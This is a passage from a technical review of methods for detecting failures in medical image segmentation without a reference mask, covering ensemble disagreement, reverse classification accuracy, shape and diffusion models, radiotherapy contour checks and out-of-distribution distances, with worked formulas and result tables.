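When Zenk and colleagues measured risk from the distance between the predicted and true surfaces instead of from Dice, the order of the methods hardly changed. This suggests that pairwise Dice did not do well just because the risk was also based on Dice. The benchmark did not include SDC, and Borges and colleagues did not compare SDC with disagreement between masks, so these two studies do not show which of the two is better.

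### When every member makes the same mistake

Pairwise Dice detects a failure only if the ensemble's masks differ, as they often did in the prostate scans. Some test patients had a coil in the rectum during the scan, but none of the training patients did. On those test scans, the ensemble's outlines varied so much that the failures were easy to spot.

On some kidney scans, the members all marked the same masses outside the kidneys and the same additional kidney, so pairwise Dice was high and these obvious errors went undetected. The kidney task still has one of the lowest AURCs in the table, which shows that a good average over 122 patients can include a few confident and serious mistakes.

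Members of an ensemble usually share their design and training data, which makes shared errors more likely. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured how far models fail on the same cases. They took 11 public pretrained networks, trained a simple segmentation layer on top of each, and counted roughly the lowest third of Dice scores in each task as failures. For *M* models whose failures have an average correlation of *r*,

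effective number of models = *M* ÷ (1 + (*M* − 1) × *r*)

With four models and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models is 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6. Across five tasks, pools of four different pretrained networks had an average effective number between 1.56 and 2.92. Fine-tuning the networks did not consistently raise this number.

When two models fail on the same scan but in different places, their pairwise Dice is low, so the failure is not silent. Choi and colleagues therefore also compared where the errors occurred. Errors overlapped much more between models built on the same pretrained network than between models built on different ones, with Dice 0.34 to 0.44 higher on the four tasks measured. This favours ensembles built from different pretrained networks. The study used 2D images and mostly very simple segmentation layers, so the exact numbers may not apply to 3D ensembles like those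 in the benchmark.

However, more varied models do not guarantee better detection. In *IMPACT-Seg*, disagreement between a 3D network and one that works on a few slices at a time detected failures with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.92, slightly below the range for five models of the same design. Five models provide more comparisons than two, which may explain the difference. Even separately trained models can share a bias, and *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* warns that their agreement then no longer indicates a correct outline.

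A mask can also be checked against the image itself, without relying on agreement. *OpenBrain* measures how much the brightness varies inside each labelled region, since a mask that spills into neighbouring tissue usually contains a wider range of values. This could expose some shared errors, but it would not help if the wrongly labelled region had uniform brightness, as an extra organ might.

### Testing one network with altered statistics

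Training several networks is expensive, and a single network can also produce different masks if something changes inside it. Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, apply this idea to gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Inside the network, a scan becomes a set of feature maps, each with an average μ and a standard deviation σ. These statistics partly reflect the scanner and its settings. The method replaces them with the statistics of a training scan, μ′ and σ′:

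new value = σ′ × (old value − μ) ÷ σ + μ′

If a feature map has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the training scan's map has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, a value of 12 becomes 3 × (12 − 10) ÷ 2 + 5 = 8. The network then completes the segmentation from the altered maps. Le and colleagues repeat this with four training scans and compute the Dice score between each new mask and the original. A low score suggests that the outline depends on the scan's appearance, which may differ between hospitals.

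They trained networks on each of two collections, BraTS and UTSW, and tested them on both. They counted the worst 20% of outlines in each test as failures. The table gives the AUROC for detecting these failures.

| Score | Trained and tested on BraTS | BraTS, tested on UTSW | UTSW, tested on BraTS | Trained and tested on UTSW | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy inside the predicted tumour | 0.871 | 0.807 | 0.760 | 0.905 | 0.836 |
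| Three-network disagreement | 0.930 | 0.899 | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.872 |
| Altered statistics | 0.932 | 0.893 | 0.842 | 0.826 | 0.873 |
| Altered statistics plus entropy | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.826 | 0.920 | 0.891 |

Altering the statistics worked about as well as comparing three networks, and adding entropy raised the average to 0.891. A clinician who reviewed the 20% of scans with the worst combined scores would see 67% of the failures, compared with 65% using the three-network ensemble and 56% using entropy alone.

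The evidence for an improvement over ensembles is weak. Three of the four tests have only 71 or 74 patients, and in the largest, with 357, the ensemble did slightly better. Le and colleagues also chose the combination using the same data they evaluated it on, and their ensemble had three members, while the one in Zenk's benchmark had five. The method needs less training than an ensemble, but with four training scans it takes 1.51 seconds per case, compared with 1.06 for the ensemble. With one training scan it takes 0.72 seconds. It also requires access to the network's internals, which hospitals seldom have for commercial products.

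The statistics carry information about the disease as well as the scanner. Le and colleagues predicted a tumour's grade from them almost as well as from the rest of the features, so a changed mask may reflect an unusual tumour rather than an unfamiliar scanner. They also trained the network to give the same outline regardless of the statistics, but segmentation did not consistently improve, and the score became worse at detecting failures.

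Missed tumours are a problem for this method too. Le and colleagues set the Dice score of two empty masks to 1, so if the network completely misses part of a tumour both before and after the change, the result counts as perfectly stable.

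## Estimating segmentation quality without a reference

Comparing several masks of one scan requires several models or access to one model's internals. Many hospitals have only the scan and the finished mask. Four kinds of method can estimate the mask's quality without access to the model, so they work with any segmentation model. Each one still needs a collection of other scans that experts have outlined correctly.

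### Reverse classification accuracy

Reverse classification accuracy treats the new mask as if it were correct and tests how well it serves to segment other scans:

1. Take the new scan and the mask to be checked.
2. Build a small segmentation model from this one scan and mask.
3. Use the small model to segment reference scans that experts have already outlined.
4. Calculate the Dice score on each reference scan and take the highest as the estimate.

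For *m* reference scans,

estimated Dice = max(Dice₁, Dice₂, …, Diceₘ)

The small model should do well on at least one reference scan if the new mask is good, and badly on all of them if the mask is bad. The method uses the highest score because a model built from a single scan works only on scans that resemble it. *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, by Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues, gives the example of a liver mask tested on 24 reference scans, with Dice scores from 0.554 to 0.898. The mask's true Dice score was 0.894, so the highest score was a much better estimate than the average, 0.82.

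The method was published in 2017, after tests on whole-body MRI scans of 35 healthy volunteers with 15 outlined organs and bones. The best "small model" involved no training. Software warped one scan to align its anatomy with another's, a process called registration, and applied the same warp to the mask. Its estimates were off by 0.05 to 0.07 on average. With a small neural network, the average error was above 0.2, probably because one scan is too little to train on.

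The method failed on the bladder, where it rated bad masks as good. The bladder is very bright on one type of MRI scan, and Valindria and colleagues suspect that even a bad mask contained enough of it for the small model to find the bladder in other images. If so, the method can overestimate the quality of masks for organs that are easy to recognise.

In *Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation*, Robinson, Valindria and colleagues (2019) applied the method to heart scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They reversed the direction of the registration by warping 100 reference scans to fit the new scan. The software applied the same warps to the experts' masks and compared each warped mask with the mask under test.

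Experts had drawn reference outlines for 4,805 of the scans. The researchers produced masks of varying quality for these scans by limiting the depth of the trees in a random forest. Of the 589 masks with a true Dice score below 0.7, the check flagged 443 (75%) and passed 146. It also flagged 77 of the 4,216 masks that scored 0.7 or higher. Its overall accuracy was 95%, compared with 88% for accepting every mask.

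These figures are for the heart as a whole, so tissue assigned to the wrong chamber still counts as correct. The table adds results for the myocardium (the heart's muscular wall) and for 900 masks from a neural network. It shows how often the check correctly sorted masks into good and poor, with the cutoff set at either a Dice score of 0.7 or an average distance of 2 mm between the two surfaces.

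| Source of masks | Structure | Accuracy with Dice limit | Accuracy with distance limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | Whole heart | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Random forest | Myocardium | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Neural network | Whole heart | 99.8% | 100% |
| Neural network | Myocardium | 5.1% | 100% |

The myocardium looks like a thin ring on these scans, so a slight error in registration greatly reduces the overlap. For the neural network's masks, the estimated myocardium Dice was wrong by 0.27 on average, and usually too low. The limit of 0.7 would have rejected nearly all of these masks. The distance limit solved the problem. But all 900 masks were good for the heart as a whole, so the 99.8% does not show whether the check would catch a neural network's failures.

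In a third test, on 7,250 scans, the only reference was one expert's visual score for three levels of the heart. The estimates broadly followed these scores. In one case, the automatic estimate was low for a clearly poor mask that the expert had scored 5 out of 6.

The check took 11 minutes per scan, which suits a large research study but is too slow for deciding whether to rescan a patient who is still in the scanner. The reference scans also have to resemble the new ones. Galati and Zuluaga (2021) point out in *Efficient Model Monitoring for Quality Control in Cardiac Image Segmentation* that registration can fail if disease has deformed the heart. When they compared six segmentation models, registration failed on the masks of one.

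### Predicting the Dice score with a network

A neural network can learn to predict the Dice score directly from a scan and its mask. This approach, called quality regression, needs many training examples with known scores, including plenty of bad masks. In *Real-time Prediction of Segmentation Quality*, Robinson, Oktay and colleagues (2018) used a random forest to make 29,292 masks of UK Biobank hearts. They picked 1,610 from each tenth of the Dice scale so that the network trained on bad masks as often as good ones.

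On 1,610 test masks, the predicted Dice score was off by 0.03 on average. Each prediction took 40 milliseconds on a graphics card, fast enough to prompt an immediate rescan. Predictions were less accurate for masks with a true Dice score of 0.5 or higher, which include most masks from a good segmentation model. The average error was 0.043 for these masks and 0.018 for the rest. For the myocardium, the errors were 0.083 and 0.027.

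The researchers acknowledge that their network can't reliably tell apart two masks of similar quality. It may also have learned to recognise mistakes typical of random forests, which other segmentation models may not make.

Few hospitals have thousands of expert outlines to train on. The same team therefore trained a second network on Dice scores estimated by reverse classification accuracy, which needs only 100 reference scans. The second network's average error was higher, at 0.14.

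In the benchmark by Zenk and colleagues, pairwise Dice came first. Quality regression often came third but did poorly on the prostate and Covid-19 tasks, possibly because both included images from unfamiliar hospitals and the prostate training set was small. The benchmark may also understate how well quality regression can perform, because Zenk and colleagues did not balance the regression network's training masks across the Dice scale.

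*SegQC*, published in July 2025, trains a network to predict the probability of an error at each voxel, then calculates quality scores from these probabilities. The voxel-level predictions show a clinician where to look, which a single number for a whole scan can't do. Specktor-Fadida, Ben-Sira and colleagues tested the method on 198 fetal MRI scans. The reference standard was a radiologist's corrections of automatically produced masks, so the test used errors that a segmentation method had made.

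In the fetal brain, SegQC found 74% of the real errors (recall 0.74), and 55% of its warnings were correct (precision 0.55). That is about 61 false alarms for every 74 errors found. For the fetal body, recall was 0.77 and precision 0.48, or about 83 false alarms for every 77 errors found. These warnings could guide someone who is already correcting a mask by hand, but that person would still have to check the rest of the scan because about a quarter of the errors are unmarked.

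### Checking the shape of the mask

A shape model needs no bad masks for its basic training. It is an autoencoder trained only on correct masks. It reconstructs a normal shape well and an abnormal one badly, so the difference between a mask and its reconstruction indicates quality:

shape score = Dice score between the mask and its reconstruction

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *An Alarm System for Segmentation Algorithm Based on Shape Model*, show a pancreas mask with a true Dice score of 0.471 and a shape score of 0.473. The two scores are rarely this close, so the researchers fitted a straight line to convert one into the other. Fitting the line requires some imperfect masks with known Dice scores.

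The table gives the average error of the estimated Dice score on three collections of pancreas CT scans. It compares the shape model with a network that predicts the Dice score directly, either from the mask alone or from the mask and the scan.

| Method | NIH | MSD | Synapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape model | 0.029 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Direct prediction from the mask | 0.063 | 0.145 | 0.082 |
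| Direct prediction from mask and scan | 0.117 | 0.219 | 0.138 |

Adding the scan made direct prediction worse on all three. Liu and colleagues argue that an organ's shape varies less between collections than its appearance does, so shape is the more reliable guide to segmentation quality.

The error also depends on how much the autoencoder compresses each mask. On the NIH scans it was 0.053 with 2 numbers per mask, 0.029 with 128 and 0.035 with 1,024. With too few numbers, the autoencoder probably cannot reproduce the normal variety of pancreases, and with too many it can also reproduce abnormal shapes.

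Galati and Zuluaga used a similar autoencoder for heart MRI. In their tests, it took about 0.2 seconds per case, compared with 20 minutes for reverse classification accuracy. They applied it to masks from six segmentation models, five of which had taken part in a public competition. It flagged all 16 cases where the competition's scoring software had reported an error, including one where the left ventricle was missing.

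It could also rank most of the models correctly by their largest surface errors, but it underestimated the size of those errors. For one model's outline of the left ventricle, it estimated 3.9 mm when the true figure was 7.0 mm. An alert threshold based on true errors in millimetres would therefore be too lenient when applied to the estimates. Galati and Zuluaga also found the method less reliable for good masks, which differ from the correct ones only in small details.

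More fundamentally, the shape model evaluates the mask without using the scan. It can pass a normally shaped mask that covers the wrong tissue, and may reject a correct mask of an enlarged or deformed organ if the training masks contained nothing similar.

### Generating a likely correct mask

The newest of the four methods uses the scan to produce a substitute for the missing expert mask. Marcianò, Chaptoukaev and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs*, call their version nnQC. It uses a diffusion model, a network that creates images by removing noise step by step:

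1. An autoencoder learns a compact code for correct masks.
2. For each slice of a new scan, the diffusion model starts with random noise, to which the software attaches the doubtful mask.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps. Two kinds of information guide it: features of the scan, extracted by a network pretrained on many medical images, and the position of the slice within the scan.
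4. The autoencoder turns the result into a substitute mask, and the software compares this with the doubtful one.

The position helps because an organ's cross-section changes from one end to the other. The comparison can use the Dice score, a surface distance or any other measure, without retraining.

Marcianò and colleagues compared nnQC with three earlier methods on 12 datasets of artificially damaged masks. One of the earlier methods, from Wang and colleagues in 2020, searches an autoencoder's codes for a plausible mask that fits the scan.

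| Method | Sees the scan | Correlation with true Dice | Average error | Seconds per sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder of Galati and Zuluaga | No | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Shape model of Liu and colleagues | No | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Search method (2020) | Yes | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| nnQC | Yes | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The Galati autoencoder did far worse here than on heart scans in its developers' study. Many of the damaged masks were extremely poor, and in one heart example the autoencoder reconstructed such a mask as blank. The two methods that use the scan did best, which seems to contradict the pancreas results. One explanation is that nnQC's image network had been trained on medical images from many sources, so differences between scanners affected it less. On scans from three collections not used for training, nnQC's average error was between 0.08 and 0.13.

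An average error of 0.12 in the estimated Dice score is still large for an accept-or-reject decision. If the threshold is 0.7, a mask with an estimated score of 0.75 could easily have a true score below it.

nnQC also needs a separate model for each organ, because its substitutes for masks with several organs contained anatomical mistakes. Marcianò and colleagues left out tumours and blood vessels, which vary too much in shape for the method to learn what a correct mask looks like. The slice position can mislead the model when a new scan covers a different part of the body from the training scans.

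The substitute reference depends partly on the mask being checked, so it can reproduce the mask's error. If it does, the two will agree and the error will go undetected. Using information from the scan and the slice position reduces this risk. With neither, nnQC's average error on heart ultrasound images rose from 0.05 to 0.27.

### Why artificially damaged masks flatter a method

Marcianò and colleagues created bad masks by shrinking or enlarging expert masks, cutting holes in them and adding stray blobs. They used the same procedure for training and testing, so the main results show how well nnQC repairs the kind of damage it was trained on. Real failures can look more plausible, like the extra kidney that every member of Zenk's ensemble marked. Artificial damage helps in training because it doesn't tie the method to the mistakes of one segmentation model, but that advantage doesn't justify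 relying on it in testing.

Damaged masks also raise the correlation by covering an unusually wide range of quality. If an estimate equals the true Dice score plus an unrelated random error,

correlation = *s* ÷ √(*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the true Dice scores and *e* that of the error. Suppose *e* is 0.10. For damaged masks spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.95, *s* is 0.26 and the correlation is 0.93. For a good segmentation model whose Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation is only 0.45. The estimate is equally accurate in both cases.

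Zenk and colleagues raise two further objections to testing on artificially damaged masks. Such masks may give weight to failures that would never occur in practice. Because no model produced them, they also cannot be used to test methods that depend on the segmentation model, such as pairwise Dice, which measures disagreement within an ensemble. A new method can then appear to be the best available without having been compared with pairwise Dice. Zenk and colleagues prefer to alter the scans realistically and test on the errors the segmentation model then makes.

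Marcianò and colleagues tested nnQC on real model outputs, but mainly to rank models. On three heart datasets, they used it to rank three segmentation models together with the expert masks and a deliberately weak method. Its agreement with the true ranking was 0.87, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for the 2020 search method. However, most of the comparisons involved the expert masks or the weak method, which are easy to place. Of the nine comparisons among the three segmentation models alone, nnQC got seven right and the search method got six. In both of nnQC's mistakes, the two models' Dice scores did not differ significantly.

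### Telling a better revision from a worse one

A quality score could also guide the repair of a mask by showing whether a change has improved it. Cao, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (November 2026), using coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. The agents built segmentation programs for 13 tasks. On the nine 2D tasks, the best programs reached 99% of the average Dice score of nnU-Net, a standard segmentation framework.

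The agents then revised their programs' masks on new scans in up to five rounds. In the first condition, they saw only the scan and the mask. In the second, they first spent an hour training their own Dice estimator on their programs' predictions and artificially damaged masks, then consulted it after each revision. In the third, the researchers told them the true Dice score after each revision. The table compares the three conditions on the same scans, counting a Dice score below 0.5 as a failure.

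| What the agent could use | Average Dice | Failure rate | Failed masks repaired, out of 38 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual inspection only | 0.700 | 18.2% | 10 |
| Its own Dice estimator | 0.709 | 16.8% | 11 |
| The true Dice score | 0.798 | 1.1% | 36 |

The agents could repair bad masks, but the learned estimator gave them almost no help. Across five measures of quality, it closed a median of 0% of the gap between visual inspection and the true score. Visual judgement was also unreliable. In a larger set of 2,107 revised cases, the agents rated 91% of their revisions as improvements, but the Dice score rose in only 50%.

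The estimators' rank correlation with the true Dice score was between 0.66 and 0.88 across different scans, but 0.25 among revisions of the same scan's mask. The correlation across scans can be higher because some scans are much harder to segment than others, and an estimator can do well by identifying the hard ones. For example, an estimator could rank ten scans perfectly but always score the worse of two masks higher for each scan. Its rank correlation across all 20 masks would still be above 0.98 if mask quality differs more between scans than within any one scan.

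Cao and colleagues found that the estimators easily separated artificially damaged masks from clean ones but could not detect small corrections to the programs' real mistakes. The 2018 regression network and the heart autoencoder were also poor at distinguishing masks of nearly equal quality.

A correlation of 0.66 to 0.88 across scans is useful for deciding which scans a clinician should review, because that decision depends on how the scans rank against each other. The ranking of masks within a scan matters when software chooses between two models' masks or checks that a correction has helped. The study covers only seven runs with estimators that agents built in an hour, so it does not rule out better results from nnQC or SegQC. The true Dice score is also an unfair standard for any of these methods, because an agent that sees this score can keep whatever change brings the mask closer to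 the hidden answer.

### Checking radiotherapy contours

Radiotherapy planning software uses contours, which are outlines of the tumour and nearby organs, to direct radiation at the tumour and away from the organs. Online adaptive radiotherapy updates the plan at each session to fit the day's anatomy. The patient lies on the treatment table while staff check and correct the new contours, so an automatic check has to be fast.

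*Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ConQuE, a system that checks contours without a reference and was developed with MRI scans from 311 patients with prostate cancer. A network receives one slice, the contour and a code for the structure (the prostate or one of six others, such as the bladder or rectum), and classifies the contour as "acceptable" or "revision required". The system runs the network 30 times with dropout on and measures uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction. If the uncertainty is too high, a clinician reviews the slice regardless of the classification. The automated check takes about 13 milliseconds per slice.

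On 31 test patients, ConQuE classified 93.9% of slices correctly. It caught 96.9% of the contours that needed revision, and 91.4% of its warnings were correct. But half of the test contours needed revision, which is unlikely in a clinic. The published figures imply that ConQuE flagged about 9% of the acceptable contours. With an average of 114 slices per patient, a patient whose contours are all acceptable would get around ten false alarms. If 5% of slices needed revision, only about 36% of the warnings would be correct.

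A clinic can set a stricter uncertainty threshold to catch more bad contours, but clinicians then have more slices to review. For most structures, the standard threshold sent fewer than 10% of slices to a clinician. Yan and colleagues suggest a stricter one for the prostate, because a bad contour there could misdirect treatment. With that threshold, ConQuE sent 33.9% of prostate slices for review and missed no bad contours. The threshold comes from only 31 validation patients and lacks the statistical guarantee that conformal methods are designed to give.

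The researchers created all the bad contours in the study by enlarging, shrinking, shifting or roughening approved contours by up to about two pixels, or 6 mm. Clinicians had drawn all the good contours by hand. The test therefore included no AI-drawn contours, which the system is meant to check, and no gross failures such as a missing organ. Yan and colleagues plan to have clinicians label contours from real treatment sessions.

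Geometric accuracy also may not reflect how much a segmentation error affects the radiation dose. The Dice score is the same wherever the missing tissue lies, but the effect on the dose can differ greatly. If a contour omits part of the rectum next to the prostate, the planning software may allow a high dose to that tissue because it is not marked as rectum. An equal omission on the far side, where the dose is lower, may hardly matter.

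The size of the organ also affects the Dice score. Shifting a square outline sideways by 6 mm gives a Dice score of 0.80 if the square is 30 mm wide and 0.95 if it is 120 mm wide. A minimum Dice score of 0.90 would reject the first and accept the second, even though both outlines have moved the same distance relative to the radiation beam. A surface distance avoids this problem but does not show which edge has moved.

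ConQuE does not predict a Dice score, but its labels also come from geometric changes to the contour. A direct test would be to make a treatment plan from the faulty contours and calculate the dose the correctly outlined organs would receive. Yan and colleagues did not do this, but they name dose information as a future addition to the system.

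## Detecting images unlike the training data

A lung cancer model may outline a "tumour" on a kidney scan, even if the scan is sharp. Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise such images by comparing them with the model's training images. Software describes each training image by a list of numbers, called features, and models how those features are distributed. A new image's score is its distance from that distribution, and a large distance means low reliability.

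### Two ways to measure distance

The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance *D*:

*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here *x* is the new image's list of features and μ is the average list for the training images. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For two features with correlation *r*, measured in standard deviations from their averages as *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

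*D*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) ÷ (1 − *r*²)

Suppose the features of a chest X-ray are the height and width of the lungs, with a correlation of 0.8 because tall lungs are usually wide. One patient's lungs are two standard deviations above average in both height and width, probably because the patient is large, so *D*² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36 = 4.4. On another image, the lungs are two standard deviations above average in height but two below in width, so *D*² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36 = 40. That combination hardly occurs in the training set, and perhaps arose here because software stretched the image.

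The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the training images form one cluster around their average. If half the training scans have a feature value near 0 and half near 10, the average is 5. A new scan with a value of 5 has a distance of 0, although it resembles none of the training scans. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by measuring how far the new image is from its *k*-th closest training image. In this example, that distance is about 5.

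Real feature lists are much longer. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) applied both distances to networks that outline the liver. For one network, trained on 337 MRI scans, inverting the covariance matrix took 2.6 hours and the result filled 75.5 GB. The average Mahalanobis distance was about 1,200 for training scans and 1.5 billion for test scans, whether the network outlined the liver well or badly. The training set was probably too small to estimate so many relationships between features, so every new scan looked unlike the training data.

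Compressing the features to 256 combinations raised the AUROC for detecting poor outlines from 0.48 to 0.93. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.87 without any compression.

### Which features to compare

The features usually come from the diagnostic or segmentation network itself, and detection can depend on which layer supplies them. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained two networks to recognise fluid around the lung, using only chest X-rays without medical devices, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect X-rays with pacemakers. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an unusual image gets a larger distance than an ordinary one. The AUROC for the two networks was 0.57 and 0.56 at the last hidden layer, where researchers commonly measure the distance, and 0.75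 and 0.76 at the best layer.

The best layer also depends on what is unusual about the image. When Anthony and Kamnitsas added artificial marks to X-rays, grey squares were easiest to detect at a different layer from white rings. A developer can therefore find the best layer only by testing on the kind of oddity the detector is meant to find, and nobody can fully predict what oddities will appear.

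*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the problem is more basic, because a classifier learns only to tell familiar classes apart, which is a different task from recognising an unfamiliar image. This fits the pacemaker result, since a network trained only to find fluid need not keep information about a pacemaker in its last layer.

Features can also come from outside the model. One source is foundation models, large networks pretrained on huge image collections, whose features suit many tasks. Another is radiomics, which uses fixed formulas to measure properties such as shape, brightness and texture. According to *Random forest-based out-of-distribution detection for robust lung cancer segmentation* (2025), radiomics can distinguish scans of different organs but has not had the same success with tumours.

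### Why an unusual image is not the same as an error

A model may handle an unusual image correctly or fail on it, and it may also fail on an ordinary image. Prostate MRI provides examples of both outcomes on unusual images. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, trained a segmentation ensemble on scans from one site, which placed the scanner's receiver coil on the body. At three other sites, which placed the coil in the rectum, the average Dice scores were 0.89, 0.63 and 0.18. All three sets of scans are unlike the training data, but most outlines from the site with the 0.89 average are probably usable.

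Even a perfect detector of unusual images can be a poor detector of errors. Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 scans, of which 100 come from a new scanner. The model fails on 20% of those and on 5% of the rest. A detector that flags every scan from the new scanner and no others gives these results:

| | Correct output | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual scan, flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Ordinary scan, accepted | 855 | 45 |

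The detection AUROC is 1, but the detector misses 45 of the 65 failures, and 80 of its 100 warnings are false alarms. For a detector that only flags or accepts,

failure AUROC = ½ × (1 + share of failures flagged − share of correct outputs flagged)

This gives ½ × (1 + 20 ÷ 65 − 80 ÷ 935) = 0.61, not far above chance. If the model failed on 90% of the unusual scans and 1% of the ordinary ones, the same detector would catch 90 of 99 failures and have a failure AUROC of 0.95. The detector's value therefore depends on how closely unusual images and failures overlap, and improving the detector cannot change that overlap.

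*Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures* (2022) introduced the Mahalanobis method for segmentation. González, Gotkowski and colleagues trained a network to outline Covid-19 lesions on 160 CT scans and set the distance threshold to accept 95% of the training scans. They tested it on 39 scans from the same collection and 70 unfamiliar scans from two others. The detection AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.61 for softmax confidence, and the detector flagged every unfamiliar scan with a Dice score below 0.6. However, it also flagged unfamiliar scans that the network had outlined well, and it missed failures on familiar scans with lesions that were very small or differed from those in training.

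In the same study, the distance was a poor guide to accuracy on scans from the researchers' own hospital. The network did significantly worse on 50 patients with other lung diseases than on 50 with Covid-19, but the detector flagged about the same share of each group, 82% and 86%.

### Comparing the two tasks on the same data

In Zenk's benchmark of segmentation methods, the Mahalanobis distance ranked first on most datasets at detecting scans from a different source, but it was not among the best methods at detecting failures. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance with pairwise Dice, which measures the agreement between an ensemble's masks. Lower AURC and higher rank correlation are better.

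| Task | AURC × 100, Mahalanobis | AURC × 100, pairwise Dice | Rank correlation, Mahalanobis | Rank correlation, pairwise Dice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain tumour | 15.3 | 10.5 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Heart | 15.0 | 11.8 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Prostate | 33.7 | 23.0 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Covid-19 lesions | 28.5 | 24.0 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Kidney tumour | 15.1 | 8.4 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

Part of the AURC gap comes from the ensemble's more accurate outlines, but the rank correlations also favor the ensemble. The most informative result is for the kidney, where the test scans came from the same source as the training scans. The failures were therefore on ordinary images, and the distance was almost unrelated to the error.

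The one partial exception was the Covid-19 task, where the Mahalanobis method sometimes ranked first when Zenk and colleagues measured errors by surface distance instead of Dice.

Classifiers for fetal ultrasound show a similar split. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether uncertainty has to come from the classifier that does the clinical task, which was to recognise whether an image shows the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They also trained classifiers on the same images to predict the scanner model, the image type and the mother's body mass index group. Combining the four tasks with eight uncertainty methods and five repetitions produced 160 models. Two of the methods measure how densely training images surround a new image in feature space, while the others mostly rely on confidence or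 predicted errors.

The best classifier for detecting unusual images depended on how the images differed from the training data. Uncertainty from the scanner classifier was clearly best for images from another hospital or from cheaper scanners in Africa. Uncertainty from the view classifier was best by far for images of other body views from the original collection. This makes sense because recognising a scanner requires attention to texture and noise, while recognising a view requires attention to anatomy.

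Wong and colleagues then used each uncertainty score to decide when the view classifier should withhold its answer. On this task, the scanner classifier's scores were worse than the view classifier's own, even on images from the new hospitals. A grainy image from a cheap scanner may still show a femur clearly. They therefore recommend choosing a score based on its intended use, whether detecting changes in the data or referring doubtful cases to clinicians.

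The distances in the liver study by Woodland and colleagues sometimes detected failures very well, which may seem to contradict these results. However, Woodland and colleagues counted a scan as out-of-distribution if its Dice score was below 0.95, or below 0.80 for the second network in the table, so their AUROCs measure failure detection.

| Network | Test scans | Counted as failures | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Softmax |
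| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRI, first UNETR | 27 | 14 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MRI, second UNETR | 352 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| MRI, nnU-Net | 352 | 349 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| CT, nnU-Net | 248 | 22 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The 0.98 depends on only three scans that counted as correct. Woodland and colleagues also tried many settings for each distance and reported the best result on the test scans, which favours the distances over softmax. The CT network had trained on 2,840 varied scans, including some with stents, needles and surgical clips, so perhaps few of its failures involved anything new to it, which would explain the weak results. In the first test, both distances were largest for six images of one patient whose liver had missing segments, although the quality of the outlines varied widely.

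### Including the mask in the comparison

Distance from the training data can detect failures better if the features describe the model's output as well as the image. Joham and colleagues tested two such scores, both using the Mahalanobis distance from correctly outlined training cases. The first uses radiomic features of the mask's shape, such as how flat or round it is. For the second, software overlays the mask on the scan in semi-transparent orange and passes the result to DINOv3, a general-purpose foundation model. The score uses only the features from parts of the image that overlap the mask.

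They tested the scores on 86 prostate scans from five new sites and 320 hippocampus scans from two. The table gives excess AURC (lower is better) multiplied by 100, calculated for each site and then averaged.

| Score | Prostate | Hippocampus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3, whole image | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| DINOv3, mask region only | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| DINOv3, mask region with mask drawn on | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Radiomics, whole image | 5.6 | 4.0 |
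| Radiomics, mask shape | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Reverse classification accuracy | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Including the mask helped with both kinds of feature. Switching to foundation models trained on medical images did not consistently help. Within sites, the performance of the two best distance scores did not differ significantly from that of reverse classification accuracy, which must align each new scan with reference scans. However, there were so few prostate patients that the test could have missed a real difference. The shape score may work less well for lesions, which have no standard shape.

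Joham and colleagues calculated results for each site because pooled results can be misleading. If nearly all outlines are good at one hospital and bad at another, a score that only recognises the hospital will rank the pooled cases well, even if it cannot tell good outlines from bad ones within either hospital. One whole-image radiomics score had an excess AURC (lower is better) of 5.5 on the pooled prostate scans but 7.5 within sites. Pooling still suits an organisation that wants to find its most difficult sites, but a hospital choosing which of its own scans to review needs the within-site result.

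### Wrong body parts, wrong views and implants

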